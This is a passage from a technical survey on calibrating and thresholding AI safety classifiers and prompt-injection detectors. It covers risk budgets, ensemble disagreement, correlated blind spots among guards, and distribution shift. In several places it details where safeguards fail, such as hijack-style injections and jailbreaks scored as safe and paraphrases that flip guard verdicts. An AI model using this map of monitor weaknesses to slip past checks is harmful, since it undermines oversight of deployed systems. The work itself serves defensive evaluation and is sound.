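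Even a proper sample of 999 gives a guarantee that holds only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn. If the examples are independent, the true miss rate has a 37% chance of being above 0.1% and a 14% chance of being above 0.2%. An operator who wants 90% confidence that the miss rate is within the limit needs more examples. These are the minimum numbers when the cut-off is the lowest harmful score:

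| Limit on the miss rate | Harmful examples for an average guarantee | Harmful examples for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 |

### Learn Then Test

Learn Then Test is a method for choosing a threshold with this stronger kind of guarantee. It can limit various error rates, and *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) uses it to limit the false omission rate, which is the share of allowed messages that are harmful. The operator sets a risk budget α for this share and a small probability δ that the method fails.

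1. Before looking at the calibration data, list some thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. At the first threshold, count the N calibration messages that the system would allow and the K harmful ones among them.
3. Compute the probability of finding K or fewer harmful messages among N if the true share were exactly α.
4. If this probability is at most δ, certify the threshold and move on to the next. Otherwise, stop and use the most lenient threshold certified so far.

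The probability in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution:

Σ C(N, i) · α^i · (1 − α)^(N − i), summed over i from 0 to K

With a budget of 5% and a δ of 10%, a threshold that allows 100 calibration messages passes if one of them is harmful, because the probability of seeing at most one would be only 3.7% if the true share were 5%. If two are harmful, the corresponding probability is 11.8%, which is above δ, so the threshold fails. Two in 100 is below the budget, but it is not strong enough evidence that the true share is below 5%.

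Testing many thresholds does not multiply the risk of a false certificate, because they are tested in a fixed order. To certify any threshold that breaks the budget, the procedure must first certify the earliest such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ. Very strict thresholds allow too few messages for the thresholds to pass any test, so Messoudi and Mansar leave them out to keep the procedure from stopping at the start.

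A δ of 10% limits how often the method issues a wrong certificate, but it doesn't mean that 90% of the certificates issued are right. Suppose a classifier's scores are random and 30% of messages are harmful. At a budget of 20%, every threshold exceeds the budget, so every certificate is wrong. The method guarantees only that it issues a certificate at most 10% of the time here.

### How calibration errors become harm

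Messoudi and Mansar also derive an identity that connects calibration to the harm among allowed messages. Let S be the score, τ the threshold below which the system allows a message, and m(S) the true frequency of harm at that score. Then:

share harmful among allowed = average of S below τ + average of (m(S) − S) below τ

The first term is the share of allowed messages that the scores predict to be harmful, and the second is the calibration error among those messages. In the invented classifier from the calibration section, 600 messages scored 0.03 and 200 scored 0.20, with 30 harmful messages in each group. If the system allows both groups, the average score is 7.25% and the true share is 60 in 800, or 7.5%. The calibration error is only 0.25 percentage points because the scores are too low in the first group and too high in the second, and these errors nearly cancel.

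If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the second term is zero, and an operator who accepts a harmful share of up to 5% could allow every message that scores below 0.05. This would usually be too cautious, because the harmful share equals the average score of the allowed messages, and most of them score well below 0.05.

ECE can't replace the second term because it averages over all messages, including blocked ones, and ignores the direction of the errors. If the system allows only a tenth of all messages, an average error of 2 percentage points over all traffic could be an error of 20 points among the allowed messages.

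### Risk budgets on six datasets

Messoudi and Mansar tested this on "System One" models, which return a score for a decision instead of writing text. Some vendors advertise these scores as calibrated probabilities. They also tested Qwen3Guard and other baselines. Four of the six datasets concern safety: two contain prompts for moderation, one contains prompt injections and one contains records of AI agents' actions. The other two concern which documents a search system should discard.

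The study tried six budgets from 5% to 50% on each of 47 pairs of model and dataset, or 282 settings in all, and compared three rules for choosing the threshold. The naive rule sets the threshold equal to the budget. The empirical rule picks the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that met the budget on the calibration data. The third rule is Learn Then Test with a δ of 10%.

| Rule | Settings with a measured risk | Over budget | Average excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
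|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 | 3.47 |

The empirical rule exceeded the budget most often, but usually only slightly. It selects a threshold that barely meets the budget on the calibration data, so sampling variation puts the test result above the budget about half the time. The naive rule doesn't tend to land near the budget, and its largest errors came from models whose scores were badly wrong.

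Learn Then Test's figure is low partly because it found no certifiable threshold in 129 of the 282 settings. At a budget of 5%, it never exceeded the budget but returned a threshold for only 10 of the 47 pairs. When it returns no threshold, the system must fall back on blocking every message or keeping every document, which few chatbot operators could accept.

The percentages also cover different settings, since each rule failed to produce a result in different cases. Across all 282 settings, the naive rule exceeded the budget in 37%, the empirical rule in 38% and Learn Then Test in 4%, so Learn Then Test still has a large advantage. But these are not 282 independent trials, because many settings share the same data and the study used only one random split of each dataset.

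Qwen3Guard was badly calibrated on the prompt-injection dataset but still useful. It ranked the prompts very well, with an AUROC of 0.968, but its ECE was 0.474. A guard that scored every prompt at 0 would have had an ECE of 0.5, because half of the prompts were injections. At a budget of 5%, the naive rule allowed every benign prompt and most of the attacks, and 47.2% of the allowed prompts were injections. Learn Then Test set a much lower threshold, at which 3.1% of the allowed prompts were injections and 77.3% of benign prompts were allowed. One likely reason for Qwen3Guard's low scores is that it estimates whether content is unsafe, and a prompt injection need not contain anything unsafe.

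Good calibration did not make up for poor ranking. On one of the document datasets, a small open model called Kev had an ECE of 0.051 but an AUROC of only 0.599, and Learn Then Test certified nothing for it at budgets of 5%, 10% or 15%. A fine-tuned version had a worse ECE (0.160) but a better AUROC (0.810). Learn Then Test certified it at 10%, where it could discard 34.1% of the irrelevant documents. Across all datasets and budgets, fine-tuning raised the number of certified settings from 13 to 31 out of 36.

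The naive rule can also be too cautious when the scores are good, as the identity predicts. A commercial model called Jev had the lowest ECE on WildGuardMix, one of the moderation datasets, at 0.034. With a budget of 15%, the naive rule allowed 68.7% of benign prompts, and 3.3% of what it allowed was harmful. Learn Then Test allowed 96.8% of benign prompts, with a harmful share of 12.8%.

These budgets would be of little use in a real chatbot. In the four safety datasets, between 44% and 67% of the test examples were harmful. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a system that allows everything has a harmful share of 0.01% and meets a 5% budget without blocking anything. A useful budget might be 0.001%. To certify that budget with 90% confidence, an operator would need about 230,000 labelled messages below the threshold, none of them harmful. When harm is rare, a limit on the false-negative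 rate is usually easier to interpret.

### A published guarantee that fails

Some methods offer a less strict guarantee than Learn Then Test on errors among accepted verdicts. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a method for language models that answer questions. The system accepts an answer if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a second model. A cascade of safety classifiers could use the same rule to decide which verdicts to escalate.

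LEC sorts the calibration answers from least to most uncertain and keeps a running total, adding 1 − α for each wrong answer and subtracting α for each correct one. It chooses the most lenient threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With α = 20%, for example, five correct answers and no wrong ones are enough to reach −1. If calibration and new questions are exchangeable, at most a share α of accepted answers will be wrong, according to the paper's theorem.

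In November 2026, *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same first author, refuted this theorem with a counterexample. In the counterexample, uncertainty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is wrong when its uncertainty is between 0.1 and 0.2 or above 0.6, and right otherwise. Wang, Ye and colleagues went through all 3,276 ways 25 calibration answers can fall into the four bands. With a target of 20%, the exact error rate among accepted answers is 20.8%.

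A simpler example also refutes the theorem. Suppose the uncertainty scores are random numbers, the model is wrong 30% of the time, and there are five calibration answers. The total reaches −1 only if all five are correct, which happens 17% of the time. When it does, the system accepts new answers, and 30% of them are wrong, compared with a target of 20%, because random scores can't be used to identify which answers to reject.

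Once LEC has used the calibration answers to set the threshold, the proof wrongly treats the new answer as interchangeable with them. LEC picks the threshold because the calibration answers below it look good, without considering the new answer. This difference does not invalidate the usual conformal argument, because moving its cut-off in one direction can never reduce the error being measured. In LEC, however, accepting one more answer can raise or lower the total. The guarantee for passing questions to a second model relies on the same step, so it has the same gap.

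The practical damage may be modest. On three question-answering benchmarks, LEC's measured error rate was above the target in 21 of 60 configurations, and the whole uncertainty interval was above it in only four of these. The November paper repairs the method by certifying a cautious threshold on separate data and then relaxing it by a limited amount. But Learn Then Test accepted more answers than the less conservative version of this repair in 51 of the 60 configurations, so an operator has little reason to prefer the repair.

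### Valid guarantees about something else

A mathematically correct guarantee can still omit the error that matters most to the operator. Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, for example, limits false alarms on benign prompts but gives no guarantee about missed attacks. It sets a separate threshold for each prompt, assuming that a benign prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable.

Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* applied the method to five classifiers, including WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service. The 150 benign prompts came from two collections of harmless requests, similar to the Equifax question, that classifiers often mistake for harmful ones. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. The method brought false positive rates to between 11% and 23%, but detection on a set of jailbreak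 prompts fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

Llama Guard 4 still caught 42% of attacks. The other four classifiers caught only 10% to 14%, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless prompts, so at these thresholds their flags carried almost no information about whether a prompt was an attack. This suggests that the four had been catching attacks largely by flagging anything that looked like one, a problem that no choice of threshold can fix.

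*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) offers a guaranteed upper limit on the average risk of a language model's finished replies. A guard model scores each claim in a reply as the main model generates it. If the score is too unfavourable, the system deletes the claim and tries again. Kang, Chen and Li compute the limit from a calibration sample, using methods related to Learn Then Test. In tests with two Llama models on two sets of harmful requests, every configuration certified for a risk of 10% stayed below that level.

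The "risk" is 1 minus the guard's probability that the reply is safe. If the guard gives a dangerous reply a 98% probability of being safe, its risk counts as 2%. The system also keeps rewriting a reply until the same guard scores it as safe enough, which favours replies that the guard wrongly scores as safe. The true share of harmful replies could therefore be well above the certified limit. To certify a limit on actual harm, an operator would have to replace the guard's scores in the calibration sample with labels from people or a more reliable judge.

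## Disagreement among several classifiers

If a classifier gives the Equifax question and a real attack the same score, they will also have the same margin, calibrated probability and conformal set. A second classifier might tell them apart by scoring them differently. Operators can treat disagreement between classifiers as a warning that a verdict is unreliable, but this only works if the classifiers make different mistakes.

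### Three measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is vote disagreement, the share of classifier pairs that reach different verdicts when each classifier applies its own threshold. If two of three classifiers flag a message, two of the three pairs disagree. This measure does not reflect how far apart the scores are. If both thresholds are 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreement, while scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement.

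Score variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, avoids this problem.

The third measure uses entropy, which expresses the uncertainty in a score p in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 bit for a score of 0.5, 0.47 bits for 0.1 or 0.9, and zero for 0 or 1. The entropy of the classifiers' average score is their total uncertainty, which splits into two parts:

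total uncertainty = average individual uncertainty + mutual information

Mutual information is zero when all the classifiers give the same score and grows as their scores differ more. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this split in 2018.

Here are the measures for two sets of three scores with the same mean:

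| | Scores 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score variance | 0.107 | 0 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average individual uncertainty | 0.65 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |

Classifiers that disagree can have the same mean score as classifiers that all give 0.5, so an operator who sees only the mean can't tell the two cases apart. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the total variance into the average of p(1 − p), where p is each classifier's score, and the variance of the scores. For one set of differing scores that average 0.5, the total is 0.143 + 0.107. When every score is 0.5, it is 0.25 + 0.

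Classifiers can appear to disagree because they are calibrated differently. For example, the same guard gives the Equifax question 0.97 before recalibration and 0.80 after it. Classifiers can also disagree because they tend to make opposite errors, such as Llama's false alarms and OLMo's misses in *Safety-Flag*. An operator should therefore calibrate each classifier on the same data before comparing scores, or choose thresholds that give each classifier the same false-positive rate before comparing votes.

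### Ignorance and ambiguity

Mutual information is meant to detect epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the case itself and remains however much data the classifier is trained on.

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes mutual information as how much the predictions would change if we knew which model parameters were correct. The sarcastic insult that 59% of raters called toxic is ambiguous, and well-trained classifiers that predict the share of raters should all score it near 0.59. Their individual uncertainty is therefore high, but their mutual information is low. For a threat in slang that was absent from their training data, the classifiers' scores may vary with chance differences in training, which would raise the mutual information.

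Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) show in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information, a measure of disagreement among classifiers, is not highest under complete ignorance. If a large ensemble's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a common way to represent knowing nothing, mutual information is only 0.28 bits. If half the scores are 0 and half are 1, it is 1 bit, even though this ensemble rules out every probability in between. They also argue that the estimate of ambiguity can't be separated from the classifiers' ignorance, because ignorant classifiers are poor judges of how ambiguous a case is.

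Experiments have had mixed results. *An Isotropic Approach* cites work in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty became almost useless when inputs were ambiguous. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), by contrast, parts of an ensemble disagreed more when the model was wrong. A separate estimate of ambiguity correlated at 0.78 with disagreement among raters on one dataset. The model learned this estimate instead of computing it from the ensemble's entropy, and the estimate tracked rater disagreement only where the training data included labels for that disagreement.

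In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested disagreement as an escalation signal for hate speech. They gave GPT-5.4-Nano five instructions, each stressing a different concern, such as preventing harm, free expression or the law. They wanted to find the quarter of 1,000 texts on which human raters disagreed most.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.61 |
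| Agreement among ten answers from one agent | 0.64 |
| Vote entropy of the five agents | 0.66 |
| Votes combined with the similarity of the agents' written reasons | 0.72 |

Using five perspectives was hardly better than asking one agent ten times. The written reasons helped more, and Wawer and Chudziak argue that scores alone can't show whether agents disagree because of their values or because they lack information. However, they were trying to predict rater disagreement, which Yadav found to be a poor guide to serious mistakes.

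### Deep ensembles

An operator can average several classifiers' scores to get a better score, or use the spread of the scores as a warning. Deep ensembles, a standard method for estimating uncertainty in neural networks, allow both.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) suggested training about five networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaging their probabilities. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, this cut the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

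One experiment trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, where an ideal network would be unsure of every answer. With more networks, the entropy of their average prediction rose for letters and stayed low for digits, probably because training makes the networks agree on digits but not on letters.

This experiment measured total uncertainty, so it doesn't show how well disagreement works by itself. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined a measure of disagreement, which equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of networks, but they used it only to choose images for inspection. More direct evidence comes from robotics. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had an ensemble predict the results of a robot's actions and treated high disagreement as a potential failure. The robot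 then avoided hazards that were missing from its training data.

Different random starts only help if training can reach different solutions. A linear probe trained with logistic loss normally has one best solution, so training it five times gives five nearly identical probes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend training such models on different random samples of the data instead. More complex probes do vary with the random start. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs with 100 random seeds, but they used the copies to select the best one rather than to measure disagreement. Selecting the best seed reduced the weighted test error by a median of only 0.003, while the best design improved on the simplest linear probe by 0.039.

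### When classifiers make the same mistakes

Suppose the service with 1,000,000 messages a day runs three filters. Each catches 90% of the 100 harmful messages and flags 0.1% of the benign ones. The results depend on whether the filters' errors are independent or completely shared:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three flag | 73 harmful, 0 benign | 90 harmful, 1,000 benign |
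| The filters disagree | 27 harmful, 3,000 benign | 0 harmful, 0 benign |
| None flags | 0.1 harmful, 996,900 benign | 10 harmful, 998,900 benign |

If the errors are independent, all three filters together miss only 0.1% of harmful messages, or one every ten days. Unanimous flags are almost always right, and nearly all the mistakes occur on messages where the filters disagree, although fewer than 1% of the messages in the disagreement row are harmful. If the errors are shared, the filters agree on every message and still miss ten harmful ones a day.

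With only two labels, classifiers that are all wrong must agree with each other. Disagreement therefore can't reveal a mistake that every classifier makes.

Real classifiers fall between these extremes. For two classifiers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both miss the same attack:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

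If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that both miss is 1% when their misses are uncorrelated, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the second classifier misses 55% of the attacks that the first one misses, so disagreement can reveal only the other 45%.

For larger groups, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compute how many independent classifiers n correlated ones are worth:

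effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten classifiers with an average error correlation (ρ) of 0.206 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more classifiers with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 4.9.

### How similar are the mistakes in practice?

Few studies have tested disagreement among safety classifiers as a measure of confidence. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, no earlier study had measured whether two safeguards fail on different inputs. Most of the evidence comes from language models that judge answers or refuse requests.

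Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two replies was better. Their main group of ten judges consisted of five open models, each used with two styles of prompt. On a set of replies compared for safety, the ten judges were equivalent to only 2.9 independent ones.

Models from different companies still made correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on a general test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On the safety comparisons, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. A panel of eleven judges that included weaker open models had the most accurate majority vote on safety, at 71.3%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they have different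 providers and architectures.

Weak classifiers often disagree because they make many mistakes, so frequent disagreement doesn't prove useful diversity. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that common diversity measures largely reflect the models' accuracy. An operator should instead label a sample of traffic and check how often the classifiers are wrong on the same messages.

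Changing the random seed in fine-tuning may add almost no diversity. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small chat models to refuse harmful requests and recorded how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They then compared the models' failure rates prompt by prompt:

| What differs between two models | Correlation of failure rates |
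|---|---|
| Only the seed used in safety training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| The pretraining seed and the pretraining data | 0.779 |

The study tested chat models with 1 billion parameters and no guard models. If guard models behave similarly, fine-tuning one base model five times would give five guards with nearly the same blind spots. Starting from five separately pretrained models would vary the blind spots more, even if the pretraining data were the same.

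Hossain and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. These figures are much lower than 0.984 partly because they compare single verdicts, while Chang and colleagues averaged up to 20 replies per prompt and corrected for the remaining noise.

Shared training data may also give classifiers the same blind spots. The security company 0DIN argues that open-source safety classifiers have this problem because they rely on a small, overlapping pool of public datasets. When 0DIN left its private attack examples, about 5% of the training data, out of its own classifier's training, AUROC on one benchmark fell from 0.954 to 0.733. The drop shows that private data can change what a classifier catches, but not whether the classifier's remaining misses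 differ from those of its competitors. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found one blind spot shared by three prompt-injection detectors from two vendors.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the most direct test. They put seven safeguards around an older chat model, Vicuna-7B, including a guard model and two linear probes that read an early and a middle layer of Vicuna. They attacked each safeguard separately and checked whether the same harmful requests got through. The results for the two probes had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.646. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.620, a difference well within the noise. Much of the similarity came from the requests, because Vicuna answered some much more readily than others. The experiment therefore can't show that the probes share a weakness of their own.

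They also gave all the safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe blocked 30 and the early-layer probe blocked none. The guard and the early-layer probe disagreed on all 786 prompts that the guard caught and agreed on the 14 that it missed. A rule that escalated their disagreements would have sent only the guard's correct verdicts to review and let all its mistakes through. Disagreement with a much weaker classifier is little evidence of whether the stronger one is right.

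### The cost of running several classifiers

Running five guard models on every message takes about five times as much computation as running one. According to Wimmer and colleagues, the computation needed for training usually limits deep ensembles to between five and ten networks, which makes their estimates of epistemic uncertainty rough.

One way to save memory is to keep a single base model and train several small add-ons, called adapters. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes mutual information from such an ensemble, though not for a safety task. The model generally still has to process the message once for each adapter. The adapters also share a pretraining run, which in Chang and colleagues' experiment made models fail on nearly the same prompts.

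Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as a language-model classifier, so running 100 of them would use less than 1% as much. But probes on the same layer read the same activations. If those activations don't distinguish an attack from a harmless question, every probe is likely to make the same mistake.

Extra safeguards can also block more harmless messages. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test on 100 benign prompts, the seven safeguards individually refused between 8% and 39% of the prompts, counting refusals by Vicuna itself. Together, these individual refusals covered 60% of the prompts, but the combined system refused 83%. The additional refusals probably came from two safeguards that changed the prompt or the way Vicuna answered, so a group of pure classifiers should not produce them. Such a group would still block every message that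 any member flagged, unless the operator required a majority to block a message or sent disagreements to review.

To save computation, an operator could run the extra classifiers only when the first one's score is close to the threshold. The extra classifiers would then never score the Equifax question, because its first score of 0.97 is too far from the threshold of 0.5.

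## How each measure behaves when the traffic changes

Operators tune a classifier on one collection of messages and then use it on another. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. For a message x with correct label y, three things can change:

- base rate: harmful messages become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before, so P(y) changes and P(x | y) doesn't
- inputs: users send different messages, but any given message is as likely to be harmful as before, so P(x) changes and P(y | x) doesn't
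- meaning of harm: users send the same messages, but the correct labels change, for example because the operator adopts a new policy, so P(y | x) changes

Real traffic often changes in several of these ways at once. They are still worth separating, because a known change in the base rate can be corrected exactly, while a change in what counts as harmful cannot be detected from unlabelled traffic.

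### When only the base rate changes

Let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is harmful are:

P(harmful | x) / P(benign | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | benign)] × [π / (1 − π)]

If only the base rate changes, from π₀ to π₁, the first factor on the right stays the same. The operator can therefore correct a calibrated score by rescaling its odds:

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

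On a benchmark where half the messages are harmful, the overall odds of harm, π₀ / (1 − π₀), are 1, and a calibrated score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one message in 10,000 is harmful in real use, the same score means odds of 99 / 9,999, or 1 to 101, which is a probability of about 1%.

| Score calibrated on a half-harmful benchmark | Probability if 1% of traffic is harmful | Probability if 0.01% is harmful |
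|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.97 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

Benchmarks with a large share of malicious prompts are common. For example, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 18 datasets to test classifiers of malicious prompts, and 47% of its 105,000 samples are malicious.

The correction adds the same number to every logit, which is −9.2 for the last column of the table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* applies the same formula to an invented safety classifier trained when 20% of posts were unsafe. If that share rises to 35%, the correction adds 0.77 to each logit, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.68. Without the correction, the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 1% to 15%, while its accuracy drops only modestly.

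Saturated scores make the correction impossible. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and a guard's number format rounds every probability above 0.998 to 1, the corrected probability for a score of 1 could be anything from about 5% to nearly 100%.

Margins still work for ranking, since the correction preserves their order, and a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate still gives 1%. Precision does change, and *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formula for any base rate:

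precision = π × share of harm caught / (π × share of harm caught + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

One prompt-injection detector in *PIDS-Bench* has a precision of 89.3% when one in 10 inputs is an injection, 43.1% when one in 100 is, and 7.0% when one in 1,000 is. In all three cases, a flag multiplies the odds that an input is an injection by about 75.

The operator also has to know the new base rate, which is hard to estimate when harm is rare. It can be calculated from the number of flags and the filter's known error rates, but a small change in the false-positive rate can make the result badly wrong. In the million-message service, 1,090 flags a day correspond to 100 harmful messages. If the false-positive rate drifts from 0.10% to 0.11%, the service gets 1,190 flags, and the same calculation gives about 210 harmful messages when there are still only 100. Reviewing the flags is more reliable.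 If reviewers find that 90 of them are harmful and the filter still catches 90% of harm, the total is 100.

For conformal sets, the effect depends on which coverage the operator chose. Overall coverage is a weighted average:

overall coverage = π × coverage of harmful messages + (1 − π) × coverage of benign messages

Suppose the prediction sets cover 99% of benign messages and 81% of harmful ones, which is 90% overall on a benchmark where half the messages are harmful. When only one message in 10,000 is harmful, overall coverage rises to about 99%, although the sets still leave out the correct label for 19% of harmful messages. If the two figures were swapped, overall coverage would fall to about 81%. Coverage within each class stays the same, so a limit on the false-negative rate still holds when the base rate changes, but a Learn Then Test limit on the harmful share of allowed messages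 is no longer guaranteed.

The effect on ensemble disagreement depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. The correction moves every classifier's logit by the same amount, so the gaps between logits don't change. But probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.0009, and their variance almost disappears. A rule that escalates messages when this variance is above 0.05 would stop escalating anything.

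### Different users and different wording

When the inputs change, the scores of benign messages can shift, so that even a carefully measured false-positive rate no longer holds. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors that read a chat model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged 12% to 27% of benign prompts written by real users, depending on the chat model. Sampling error with 200 prompts could plausibly explain a rate of 8%, but not 12%.

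Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts gave better control of false positives. It also showed that some detectors with a high AUROC caught few attacks of certain types. Changing the examples a detector uses for comparison could improve its coverage of one type of attack but reduce its coverage of others.

Scores can also change when the meaning of a text stays the same. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a language model to paraphrase chatbot replies and checked whether six guard models changed their verdicts. One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 2% probability of being unsafe, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", 59%.

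High harm scores were much less stable under paraphrasing than low ones. Among replies that a guard scored as at least 75% likely to be unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that the guard classified as safe. Fewer than 1% of replies scored as at least 75% likely to be safe had a paraphrase classified as unsafe. The size of the difference is uncertain, because percentages such as 50, 60 and 75 suggest that the unsafe group was small. The paraphrasing model may also have softened some harmful replies, although Pinneri and Louizos filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning.

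They then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. Training towards the average score made verdicts very consistent, partly because it pushed scores towards "safe", but accuracy fell. A more cautious target reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81% and slightly improved accuracy for five of the six guards. It also lowered ECE by up to 40%. The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles such as legal language or pirate talk. For Llama Guard 3, changed verdicts became rarer among replies it had scored as unsafe, but rose from 6% to 10% among those it had scored as safe.

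### Confident misses on unfamiliar attacks

New attacks are a more serious change in inputs. Liu and colleagues had already found poor calibration on jailbreak prompts. Biswas examined the errors that matter most to an operator, attacks that a detector scores as safe. Biswas tested the prompt injection detectors ProtectAI-v2 and Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, the latter in two sizes (86 million and 22 million parameters).

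Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts, then froze it and applied it to five kinds of test data from four datasets. One kind contained only benign prompts. The others contained these attacks:

- direct: an injection sent as an ordinary prompt
- harmful text: a scam or misinformation inserted into a document
- hijack: an instruction in a document that changes the model's task, such as translating its answer, without any harmful content
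- jailbreak: a prompt meant to get past the model's safety training, often through role-play

Biswas also tested a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a prompted judge, using the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its score. The table shows the share of attacks missed, with AUROC in brackets:

| Attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
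| Direct | 54.8% (0.882) | 53.2% (0.942) | 83.7% (0.777) | 31.2% (0.960) |
| Harmful text | 65.0% (0.444) | 21.7% (0.894) | 90.0% (0.694) | 46.7% (0.929) |
| Hijack | 69.3% (0.424) | 69.3% (0.625) | 96.7% (0.585) | 80.5% (0.909) |
| Jailbreak | 13.6% (0.986) | 1.0% (0.993) | 8.3% (0.955) | 8.1% (0.961) |

The three detectors' miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but their confidence in the misses hardly varied. Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's attack score. Severity was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. The judge's severity was 1.000 for every type of attack.

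This result is less striking than it sounds, because severity was bound to exceed 0.97. A missed attack must score below the threshold, and the three detectors' thresholds were only 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the average score of the missed attacks was 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold. In logits, that is a margin of only about 0.7 to 3.4. An operator who reads the score as a probability could therefore think a missed attack almost certainly safe, while one who reads it as a margin could think it fairly close to the boundary.

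Biswas concludes that escalating low-confidence verdicts would not help, because the misses don't look uncertain. That is right for a rule that escalates scores near 0.5. Escalating every document that scores just below the threshold would catch some of the misses but also include many benign documents.

### Why a low calibration error can hide missed attacks

Biswas also proves that ordinary ECE, computed over attacks and benign messages together, doesn't bound how severe misses can be. Suppose a test set of N messages includes m attacks that the detector scores at e or lower, where e is close to 0.

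1. The severity of these misses is at least 1 − e.
2. In a bin of n messages, each missed attack raises the share of harmful messages by 1/n. The bin's weight in the ECE is n/N, so each miss adds at most 1/N.
3. Together, the misses add at most m/N.

If the number of benign messages grows while m stays fixed, m/N approaches zero, but the severity remains at least 1 − e. The whole ECE approaches zero if the detector also scores the benign messages near 0. In the million-message service, the ten attacks that the filter misses each day can add at most 0.001 percentage points to the ECE.

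The clearest example is the larger Prompt-Guard model on harmful text in documents. Its pooled ECE was low, at 0.062, but its ECE on the attacks alone was 0.907. The low pooled ECE is little evidence that the detector works, because only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks and a detector that scored every document at 0 would have had a pooled ECE of 0.072.

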